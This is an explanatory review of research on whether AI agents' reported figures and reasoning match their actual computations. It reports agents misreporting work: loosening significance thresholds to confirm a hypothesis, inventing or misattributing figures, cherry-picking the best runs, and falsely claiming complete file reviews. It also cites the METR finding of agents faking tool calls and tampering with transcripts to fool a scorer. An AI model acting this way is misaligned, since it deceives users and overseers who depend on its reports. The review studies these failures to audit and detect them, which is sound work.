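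Instructions can change an agent's verdict while barely changing its calculations. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) told Claude Code and Codex to choose the result closest to the hypothesis from among defensible analyses. Across 20 runs of each agent, the estimated effects barely changed. Codex's verdicts also hardly changed, but Claude Code's did. In one run, the agent loosened the significance threshold to make use of a p-value of 0.10. Recomputing the estimates would not reveal this kind of bias, because it is in the conclusion drawn from them.

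In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents had to reproduce published results. For some results, the data or code was missing, and the correct response was to report this. Prompts that encouraged the agents to confirm the published findings lowered accuracy on the tasks with missing data or code from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex, although accuracy over all tasks did not fall.

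### How much of the variation comes from the task

Human analysts also disagree about the same data. In the original study of red cards, 29 human teams analysed one dataset, and Rewolinski and colleagues had three data scientists score the teams' reports on the agent's scale. They rated 76% of the human reports as a yes, compared with 86% of the agent's runs. With only 29 teams, the 95% interval for the human share is about 58% to 88%, which includes the agent's 86%, so the two shares could be the same. The human answers were more evenly spread than the agent's, which clustered around 70 and 40.

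Part of the instability therefore comes from the question, which has no single correct analysis. But this comparison used only the real version of one well-known dataset, so it does not show how often human analysts would find a pattern in shuffled data. The question's ambiguity also does not explain why an agent would treat a p-value of 0.78 as support.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) traced similar disagreements to particular choices. They had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large US stock fund. The middle half of the agents' estimates of the change in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. The choice between measuring volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, this range was at most 0.25 points.

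Both measures are valid, but a confidence interval from an analysis using one would not show that the other gives a different answer. The fraud agent has the same problem if it can define a "new" policy as either under 30 days old or under a year old. Before relying on the agent's confidence, the insurer would need to know whether the conclusion holds under both definitions.

When other agents reviewed the reports and the analysts revised them, the spread of estimates hardly changed. It shrank sharply after the analysts saw the five best-rated reports, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. When agents agree because they imitated the same reports, their agreement adds little evidence beyond those reports.

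### Good measurements and weak conclusions

An agent can also reach the wrong conclusion from sound measurements. *AgenticPosesRanker* (Khiari, Mahmoud and Lill, 2026) describes an agent for molecular docking, which predicts how a drug molecule sits in a protein. A docking program proposes many positions, called poses, and the agent has to pick the one closest to the position found by experiment. Six conventional programs measured properties of each pose, such as strain in the molecule and clashes between atoms. GPT-5 then weighed the results, ranked the poses and stated how much each measurement had counted.

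The agent picked the right pose for five of ten proteins. Choosing at random would have succeeded 7.7% of the time, so the measurements did help. But Smina, an existing scoring program, also got five right, because the researchers had chosen the proteins so that it would be right on half of them. The agent was right on four of the five that Smina got right and one of the five that Smina got wrong. With ten proteins, the 95% interval for the agent's accuracy is about 24% to 76%, too wide to tell whether the agent is better or worse than Smina.

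The agent's stated weights closely matched the measurements on which its chosen pose stood out (median correlation 0.83), and the match was similar whether the choice was right or wrong. A chemist checking the explanation against the measurements would therefore have found it convincing either way. Khiari and colleagues conclude that the six programs left out properties that matter. If so, more careful reasoning about the same measurements would not have fixed the errors.

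An agent can also become more willing to answer when it is given figures that contain no useful information. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked models questions that nobody can reliably answer in advance, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could answer with a probability, search the web or decline. They answered 24.5% of the time without market data, 37.6% with a panel of real market indicators and 36.8% with a panel of invented ones.

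A model can answer without being overconfident, since a stated probability of 52% expresses near-total uncertainty. In a related test with a full panel of indicators, models answered 54% of the time, but only 7.5% of responses gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%. The stated probabilities barely changed as Aggarwal added data. The effect also varied by model, with three of the twelve responding strongly and four never answering. But for an agent that can block payments, how readily it acts matters as much as the probability it states.

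### When a tool returns a wrong result

The agents' tools discussed so far worked correctly. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in the output of three tools and counted how often 14 models repeated the error in their final answer. They also looked separately at questions that each model had answered correctly without the tool.

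| Tool | Task | Repeated the error | Repeated it despite a correct answer without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | factual questions | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second agent | summaries of documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The smaller arithmetic errors changed a result by up to a factor of two, and half also reversed its sign. When the result was wrong by a factor of between two and about a hundred, the models still repeated it 24.5% of the time. Muse Glimmer-30B repeated 4.9% of the smaller arithmetic errors, while GPT-5.4-nano repeated 60.4%, although it solved 93.6% of the problems without the tool. Larger models usually did better, but not with every tool. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each repeated the error about half the time.

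The rates measure how agents respond to tool errors, not how often tools make them. Real code interpreters rarely print the wrong number. Databases with wrong labels and web pages with false statements are far more common, and agents accepted false search results most readily.

Errors matter more when one tool's output feeds another. On tasks that required both retrieving a fact and doing a calculation, average accuracy was above 98% when both tools worked and between 20% and 26% when both returned errors.

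Some agents noticed the error but still gave the user the wrong value, usually without a warning. Before doing so, they made extra tool calls, questioned the result in their reasoning traces and sometimes wrote down the correct value. Instructing agents to verify tool results made them copy fewer errors from each of the three tools and mostly preserved accuracy when the tools were right. Labels that marked a search result as unreliable helped less.

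## Are the figures in an agent's report the ones it obtained?

Agents' reports often contain figures that do not match the agents' own records, even when the agents did most of the work. In a sample of agent-written scientific papers, roughly a quarter to a third of the numbers lacked proper support in the agent's files. Most of these were real results that the agent had attached to the wrong experiment or quantity, so searching the files for the number would usually have found a match.

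### Four failures of provenance

An agent may report a figure that its experiment did not produce. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that removed half of the connections in a small neural network. The agent reported an energy use of about 596 picojoules, but its saved results showed 1,191.4, the same as before the removal. It had halved the number while writing the report because it assumed the hardware would skip the missing connections.

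An agent can also report a real figure as a measure of the wrong thing. In a paper on quantum computing, an agent reported that its method needed 1.57 times as many of a certain operation. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found 1.57 in the agent's files only as a time in seconds.

Agents can also report the best figure from many runs without saying so, as in p-hacking. InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, asks agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper they have not seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gain. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, summarising the full results, say that agents did many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed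 improvement remained without this selection, which the rules did not allow. Selection alone can create an apparent improvement. If an agent tests 20 fraud rules that are each right 70% of the time, each on a different set of 100 claims, the best score will average about 78%.

Finally, an agent can calculate correctly from inputs it invented. If the insurance agent had made up the outcomes of eight of its twenty past claims, 17 divided by 20 would still be 85%. An agent that wrote a review of medical-style trials did something similar with more elaborate statistics.

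### Tracing each number in a paper

The papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied come from a benchmark in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen scientific papers and were instructed to make every number traceable to a log entry. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, failed 114 of the 135 submissions on integrity. Most often, the agent had claimed work it had not done or given numbers that contradicted its records.

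A failed integrity check does not show whether an agent invented a number or misattributed it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand.

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable: the files give this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source: the files give this value only for something else | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |
| Not a result, such as a setting | 45 |

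Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers had a wrong source, after correcting for a sample that deliberately included extra numbers likely to be traceable. Typically, the agent reported a standard deviation as an average, or credited the new method with a result from the method it was supposed to beat. None of the six missing numbers was clearly fabricated, since some came from earlier literature and the agent may have calculated others without saving the calculations.

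Two members of the research team independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 93.8%, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.89. It was 0.75 before one of them revised four labels after a check against the written rules. When the same person relabelled 20 earlier numbers, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source", so the sample may understate the problem.

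These results are compatible with the finding that papers often claimed work the agent had not done, because a paper can describe an experiment that never ran and give no number for it. The labelled sample also left out whole numbers, most of which are counts, indices or years. It would therefore miss the insurance agent's "17 of 20" and a paper's claim of ten repeat runs when there were nine, an error the AI judge caught.

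Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that traces numbers automatically. It collects each number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, together with the words around it. It then searches the result files and logs for values that round to the same number, ignoring the paper's own text and the agent's notes. For each match, it compares the set of words around the number in the paper, $C$, with the set of words that label the value in the file, $E$:

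$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

If the sentence supplies nine words and the label four, three shared words give a score of 3/(√10 × √9), or 0.32, while one shared word gives 0.10. The program certifies a number only if its best score is at least 0.12 and is higher than the scores of ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for 0.4583. Comparing against decoys guards against chance matches in files with many similar numbers.

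One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the program certified it after finding 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries in the files, but the program did not certify it because the best match was a training setting.

Of the 85 human-labelled numbers that the program certified, 78 (92%) were labelled traceable. But the program would certify only about 23% of all numbers, and most of the rest are traceable too, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error. Searching only for the value accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the labellers, recognised nearly all the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7.

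Across 99 papers, the program certified an average of 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers (based on four papers), 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. It certified only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers, although the AI judge rated Opus's integrity almost as highly as Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the judge checked a few headline numbers, which Opus reported correctly, and missed problems in the rest.

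The human labels validate the tracing of individual numbers, but not the AI judge's verdicts on whole papers. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 30 of the papers with the same criteria and passed 12 on integrity, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed 6 of the 30. The total of 114 failures therefore depends partly on the choice of judge, and nobody checked which judge was closer to a human expert.

### Claims to have read everything

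The insurance agent's "17 of 20" is also wrong if the agent opened only twelve of the files. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents accurately report how much they have read. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, such as auditing a billing service's code or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for every model to process at once, and the prompt asked agents to report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as touched if a tool returned even one line found only in that file.

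Researchers planted defects in a set of files, then tested twelve models on them in 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one required file untouched. The table shows how many defects the agents missed.

| Type of run | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and the agent said so | 152 | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, and the agent did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
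| Incomplete, but the agent claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Of the incomplete runs, 80.4% were misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose that its review was incomplete. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file.

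Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the evidence had appeared in their tool results, and only 1.8% when some or all of it had not. The false claim did not cause the missed defects, since agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, though admissions were more common in the proof-checking task, where the defects were harder to spot. But a false claim hides from readers that the review is incomplete, which removes their reason to look further.

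In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to other agents. This raised the share of complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete ones were still misleading, depending on the model.

These rates may not apply to ordinary tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and spread the evidence across them, because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. However, their measure of reading was lenient, as 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read fewer than half of the lines.

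### A meta-analysis with invented data

In one of the 800 runs that Fei and colleagues examined, an agent running on MiniMax-M3 wrote a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. When the agent tried to fetch one study's data, the tool replied that the averages, standard deviations and exact p-values were in images it could not read, and that it could not fabricate or estimate them.

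The agent then filled in missing data in its code. For one study of weight gain, it assumed that the untreated group gained about 2,800 g on average and worked out the other averages from fragments of the study's text. From these and other inputs it calculated Hedges' $g$, the difference between the treated and untreated averages divided by the groups' pooled standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. It reported a $g$ of 0.29 at a dose of 5% (95% interval −0.07 to 0.94) and a significant negative effect at 15% ($g$ = −2.55, p = 0.047).

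Such results can depend heavily on the invented inputs. As a simplified example, suppose a study reports only that treated animals gained 3% less than untreated ones, with 20 animals in each group. If an agent assumes an untreated gain of 2,800 g and a standard deviation of 100 g, the difference is 84 g, $g$ is about −0.8 and the p-value is about 0.01. If it assumes a standard deviation of 200 g instead, $g$ is about −0.4 and the p-value is about 0.19. Both calculations are correct, but whether the effect is significant depends on the agent's guess.

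Fei and colleagues treat the meta-analysis as a borderline case of fabrication because some of the data came from the studies, the agent called its step a "reconstruction", and it had once refused to fabricate. They also describe invented results as rare, which fits Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 (3 of 100 runs each) but not Qwen3.7-Max (36 of 100). An AI judge produced the counts, and Fei and colleagues do not report how accurate it was for this failure.

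Claims without support in the agent's code or logs were much more common than invented evidence, appearing in 60.5% of all runs. They were about equally frequent in all eight systems, whereas the strongest systems invented evidence much less often. Stronger models may therefore invent less data without becoming much better at checking their reports against their files.

### Values that no tool returned

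Agents can introduce unsupported values even in short tasks. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 questions that each required a tool call, such as looking up a share price. The tool returned a value different from the one a model might remember, so the answer showed whether the model had used the result. The table gives the share of the 750 questions on which each failure occurred.

| Model | No valid tool call | Result not used | Invented details added to the result |
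|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |
| Range for all 19 models | 11.8–28.5% | 0.7–30.4% | 0.1–2.4% |

Models rarely added invented details once they had called the tool. They more often answered without making a valid call, although such an answer does not necessarily contain a made-up value. Two models that Soni left out of the ranking made no valid calls, yet some of their answers named a tool as the source and gave plausible values. For one of them, the lack of valid calls may be partly due to the software that reads tool calls.

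The low rates in the last column probably understate the problem in long reports. Each question needed only a simple lookup, so a model had little chance to confuse one result with another, whereas a research agent may produce thousands of results. A model that always repeats what a tool returns would also do well on this test, but badly when the tool is wrong, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues.

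### What a log of tool calls can expose

All four failures can produce a figure with several decimal places, so a precise figure may not be the measurement it appears to be. A misattributed figure is a real measurement of something else, and arithmetic on invented inputs produces as many decimals as arithmetic on real ones. Confidence intervals and p-values don't reveal these failures, because they are calculated as if the inputs were real data and account only for chance. Precision does help an auditor who has the files, since 0.87487 is less likely than 0.1 to match an unrelated value.

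A log of tool calls can help expose each failure, but the auditor has to look for different things.

| Failure | Evidence in the log | How an auditor could still be misled |
|---|---|---|
| Figure never computed | No tool result contains the figure | The model may have done a correct sum while writing |
| Real figure attached to the wrong thing | The figure appears under a different label | A search for the value alone succeeds |
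| Figure selected from many runs | The other runs and their results | Some runs may be in another session's log |
| Figure derived from invented inputs | The code contains inputs that no source supplied | Rerunning the code gives the same figure |

A false claim to have read every file is easier to expose, because the log shows which files' contents reached the agent.

The log has to come from software that the agent cannot alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

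## Does the agent decide by the figures it has computed?

Agents do not always decide by the figures they have computed. One model usually worked out which option a formula favoured and then chose another. Agents have also calculated a correct result but failed to carry it into their answer, and some small models adopt a tool's verdict almost every time. An agent's written reasoning does not reliably show which of these happened, because a model may decide before it writes the reasoning that seems to lead to the decision.

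### A formula computed and then ignored

The clearest evidence comes from a *bandit* task, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". An agent chooses among several buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own fixed average. The agent does not know these averages and has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. It has to balance pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far against trying others that might be better.

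The *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm is a standard way to strike this balance. After $t$ presses, it gives each button $i$ the score

$$\text{UCB}_i = \bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the button's average reward so far and $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has pressed it. The algorithm then presses the button with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is larger for buttons with fewer presses and infinite for a button with none, so the algorithm tries every button at least once.

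Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, told Google's Gemma2 27B to write down this algorithm, compute the scores and act on them. In one example, the model had pressed the blue button four times and the green one seven times, and had not tried the others. The correct scores after these 11 presses are:

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
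| Blue | 4 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 1.58 |
| Green | 7 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.62 |
| Any other | 0 | none yet | infinite | infinite |

The model made some arithmetic errors, giving blue 1.17 and green 1.47, but it correctly wrote that the untried buttons had infinite scores. It then pressed green, on the grounds that green's score was "high enough to warrant another try".

Across 64 games of 50 presses, the model's scores pointed to the right button 87% of the time. Even when they did, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58%, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this last figure at 64%.)

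In every case in the 58%, Gemma passed over a button it had never pressed, because once an agent has tried every button, the best of them is also the one the formula favours, and Schmied and colleagues count pressing it as correct. Gemma's choice among the buttons it had tried still matched the scores. When the researchers made the model try every button first, its results came close to those of the UCB algorithm. Its main problem was therefore that it explored too little, and the experiment does not show that it ignores its own figures in general.

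### Do later models do better?

Gemma2 dates from 2024, and nobody seems to have published the same test on a leading 2026 model. In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in small models that answer questions about scientific papers. A model may correctly work out that the answer is probably in another section but repeat the same search, or it may keep searching when it already has enough evidence. They suggest the cause is the same gap between working out what to do and doing it.

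Newer models show a smaller gap than Gemma2 in a medical test, although the two measures are not directly comparable. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) examined decisions about cancer treatment. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the model mentioned the correct next step in its reasoning but did not follow it in its decision. The gap was largest in the most cautious models, which often listed the right treatment among two or three that the guidelines allowed, then asked for more information. A model can mention a treatment without concluding that it is best, so some of these cases may not be failures to act on a conclusion.

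*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that part of the gap between agents' figures and their decisions comes from models' difficulty in acting at random, even when they have the right probabilities. This could affect strategies that call for randomness, but the UCB algorithm needs it only to break ties. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test of stock management, examines whether poor decisions come from wrong conclusions or from a failure to act on right ones. It compares each agent with an ideal decision-maker that has only the same information, and separately checks whether the agent's stated reasons identified the problem.

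The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to avoid the gap by having the model write the algorithm as code and an interpreter run it. An insurer could do this with any fraud rule it can write down exactly.

### A correct result that does not reach the answer

Even when a program does the calculation, the agent still has to read the result and use it. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) had agents answer 158 multiple-choice questions using PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. In one set-up, the agent saw the simulator's full report immediately. In the other, it saw a table of contents and had to open the sections it wanted. In both set-ups, the agent could also have the simulator write chosen results to a separate file, with more digits than in the report.

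PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 of the agents' simulations. For questions with numerical answers, they checked whether the agent had computed the correct value, whether it had seen that value and whether it had answered with it. The last column of the table is the product of the three rates.

| Model | What the agent saw first | Computed the value | Saw it, if computed | Answered with it, if seen | All three |
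|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | full report | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 | table of contents | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | full report | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | table of contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | full report | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | table of contents | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% | 65% |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the correct value about as often in both set-ups, but they answered with it less often when they started from a table of contents. In 42% to 60% of those runs, the three GPT models never opened the report and often answered from their own file instead. For one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and GPT-5.1's own file gave 2.75065. The model cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750. Where cutting off digits led to a wrong option, GPT-5.2 chose that option 26 times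 out of 35, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it once in 35.

To rule out the simulations as the cause, Zhang and colleagues took completed GPT-5.2 simulations for 131 questions and continued each one in both set-ups. The model answered 71.2% correctly with the full report and 61.8% with the table of contents. The 95% interval for the difference was 4.6 to 14.5 percentage points.

Telling the models to take the answer from the report almost eliminated the errors, and the GPT models then answered correctly about 99% of the time when they had seen the right value. Telling the models to round correctly did not help, so the errors came more from their choice of file than from any lack of knowledge about rounding.

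The wrong options in these questions typically differed from the right one only in the last digit, and an insurer would rarely care whether a fraud probability was 0.850 or 0.851. But the study also shows that an agent's overall accuracy can hide its failure to use the results it computes. GPT-5.4 had no clear loss of accuracy with the table of contents, because it computed the correct value more often, which offset the results it failed to use.

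### Agents that adopt a tool's verdict

Some agents tend to do the opposite and let a tool decide. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) asked Qwen2.5 models to sort scientific papers into 40 subjects. The agents could call a graph neural network trained on the papers' text and the citations between them. This tool returned a subject, a confidence and, on request, a score for how likely it was to be wrong.

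Agents using a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the same answer as the tool 60% of the time. This rose to 97% with 3 billion parameters and 98% with 7 billion. The largest agent made only one tool call in 83% of cases, so it accepted the suggested subject without checking the score that indicated possible errors. The next table compares that agent's accuracy with and without tools.

| Share of linked papers on the same subject | Tool alone | Agent with the tool | Agent without tools |
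|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 30% | 29% | 16% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 20% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 42% |

Following the graph model was sensible on average, because the agent was much less accurate without it. Wang and Vemuri emphasise a missed opportunity in cases where most linked papers shared a subject. In those cases, an agent that could look up the linked papers' subjects was right 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent that followed the graph model. Each agent had only one of these tools, so the second could not have looked up the subjects, but it could have checked the warning score or considered its own reading of the paper.

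The rise with model size also comes from a single family of small models, and nearly all of it was between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Two other models of about 7 billion parameters, Mistral and OLMo, agreed with the tool only 53% and 60% of the time. Disagreeing with the tool did not make them more accurate than it, since they were right 32% and 36% of the time, while the tool alone was right on 49% of the same papers.

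If the fraud agent treats a scoring program this way, its statement that it flagged the claim because the program returned 0.85 may well be faithful. But the insurer would be wrong to count the agent's agreement with the program as a second opinion.

### Does the written reasoning produce the decision?

When a reasoning trace cites a figure and then reaches a verdict, the figure may not have led to the verdict. Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that models can rely on a hidden cue and leave it out of their explanations. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning at first makes reasoning traces more faithful, but the improvement levels off before they are fully faithful. Two 2026 studies examined models' internals to find out when the decision forms.

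Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large open models, as they reasoned through multiple-choice questions. They used three methods at each point in the trace:

- a probe predicted the model's final answer from its activations;
- the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once;
- another model read the text so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer.

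On MMLU-Redux, a set of general knowledge questions, the first two methods could often identify the final answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA Diamond, which has harder science questions, all three began near chance and improved gradually. To compare the sets, the researchers measured the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement over the trace, where 0 means both improved at the same pace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227.

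Reasoning therefore contributes more to the answer when the question is hard for the model. Results from smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 also support this, because their answers to the general knowledge questions were harder to predict at the start. An insurer has the most reason to doubt the reasoning on routine claims, where the agent may have settled on a verdict from the first lines of the form.

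An answer that a probe can predict early is not necessarily final. On one question about the Python programming language, DeepSeek-R1 at first favoured an answer that fitted an older version. Late in its reasoning it identified the version as Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Reconsiderations (such as "wait"), sudden realisations and backtracking were less than half as frequent in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout as in the others. However, they did not reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction, so a single "wait" does not show that the model is changing its answer.

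On the easier questions, much of the later text was unnecessary. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the model's accuracy and cut the text by 68%.

### Reversing a decision from inside the model

Agents constantly decide whether to call a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict this decision from the activations of two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, before the models had written any reasoning. The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and question set, and above 0.95 in three of them.

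Because the probe might only have detected which requests obviously needed a tool, the researchers steered the activations towards or away from a tool call. At the highest steering strength, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the questions and whether the steering was towards or away from a call. Steering along an unrelated direction reversed none.

The reasoning usually changed to fit the new decision. In one case, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it could not play music, but with steering it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool, and set the volume to 100. On one set of questions, steering made Qwen call a tool in 62 of 100 cases where it otherwise would not have. Two AI judges agreed on how the reasoning had changed in 58 of the 62. In 53 of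 those 58, Qwen invented facts, settings or user wishes, and in the other 5 it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it.

A model can thus argue for a decision that someone else has induced. The reasoning may still affect the decision, since the researchers reversed fewer decisions when they steered Qwen with its reasoning turned off.

| Questions and direction | Decisions reversed with reasoning | Decisions reversed without reasoning |
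|---|---|---|
| When2Call, away from a tool call | 49% | 18% |
| When2Call, towards a tool call | 62% | 29% |
| BFCL, away from a tool call | 26% | 20% |
| BFCL, towards a tool call | 53% | 27% |

If the reasoning had no effect on the decision, steering should have worked about as well without it. Steering may have distorted the reasoning, which then helped to change the decision. But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote, so a longer text also gave the steering more opportunity to affect the decision. For the same reason, the experiment does not prove that the model's state before reasoning determined the decision by itself.

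### How a model adds 36 and 59

A model can add correctly and still give a false account of how it did so. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two paths at once. One path estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out that the last digit was 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

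When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the standard school method, and it gives the right answer, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, and separately developed its own way of adding during training. Checking that each step of the explanation is correct therefore doesn't show how the model produced the answer.

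In this example the model gave its answer before explaining it, so the explanation could not have affected the sum. A model can also carry out the steps it writes. When the same model had to find the square root of 0.64, it described taking the square root of 64, and its activations contained that step. On a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, it described a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When the model had a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to that answer.

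According to Anthropic, such tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needs several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. It is not yet practical for checking the long transcript behind an insurance decision.

### Changing the figure

Changing a figure while keeping everything else the same would show whether it affected the decision. Anthropic's researchers ran this kind of test inside a model. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin". When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step of identifying the state had contributed to the answer.

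The insurer can do the same from outside, without access to activations. It can change the agent's search result from 17 frauds in 20 past claims to 6 in 20, edit the files to match, and run both versions several times. The effect of the count is then

$$\Delta = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{count set to 17}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{count set to 6})$$

Suppose the agent counts 17 fraudulent claims among 20 similar ones and flags the new claim in 18 of 20 runs. If it flags the claim in only 5 of 20 runs when given a lower count, the estimated effect is 0.65, and the count clearly mattered. If it still flags the claim in 17 of 20 runs, the estimated effect is 0.05, which could easily be due to chance, and the agent's explanation that it flagged the claim because of the count is doubtful.

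The insurer has to change the figure where the agent receives it, because the agent has already decided by the time it writes the final report. The insurer also has to change every copy of the figure, since the chemistry agents often had the same result in two files. The change has to be large enough to affect the decision, because even an agent that relies on the count might reasonably flag the claim at both 17 and 16 frauds.

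An agent may have used a figure even if changing that figure leaves the decision the same. If the high count and a suspicious address would each be enough for a flag, changing only one leaves the flag in place, so the insurer has to change both to see an effect. If changing a figure does alter the decision, the figure had an influence, but this does not confirm a statement such as "the claim amount counted for 40%".

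## Can models say how much each factor weighed in a decision?

Models can often identify which factors mattered in their decisions, but their figures for each factor's weight are unreliable. Researchers have estimated these weights from models' choices and compared them with the weights the models report. For models without special training in reporting, the correlation was about 0.5, and the factor they named as most important matched the one with the largest estimated weight about 60% of the time. If a model reports that the claim amount counted for 40% of a decision, the amount probably had some influence, but a claims handler has little reason to trust that figure.

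### Estimating weights from choices

A *revealed weight* is the influence of a factor on a model's decisions, estimated from its choices and not from what it says. Suppose the insurer repeatedly shows its agent two claims, A and B, and asks which to investigate first. The insurer rates every claim as low, medium or high on four factors and codes the ratings as −1, 0 and 1. For each factor $f$, $d_f$ is claim A's rating minus claim B's. *Logistic regression* assumes that the probability $p$ of choosing A follows

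$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

and finds the coefficients that best fit the agent's choices. The revealed weight of a factor is $\beta_f$, while $\beta_0$ captures any habit of preferring the claim labelled A. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used this formula and a simple rule for finding the factor that decided a single choice. The table applies it to one pair of claims, with invented coefficients and $\beta_0$ set to 0.

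| Factor | Claim A | Claim B | $d_f$ | $\beta_f$ | Contribution $\beta_f d_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
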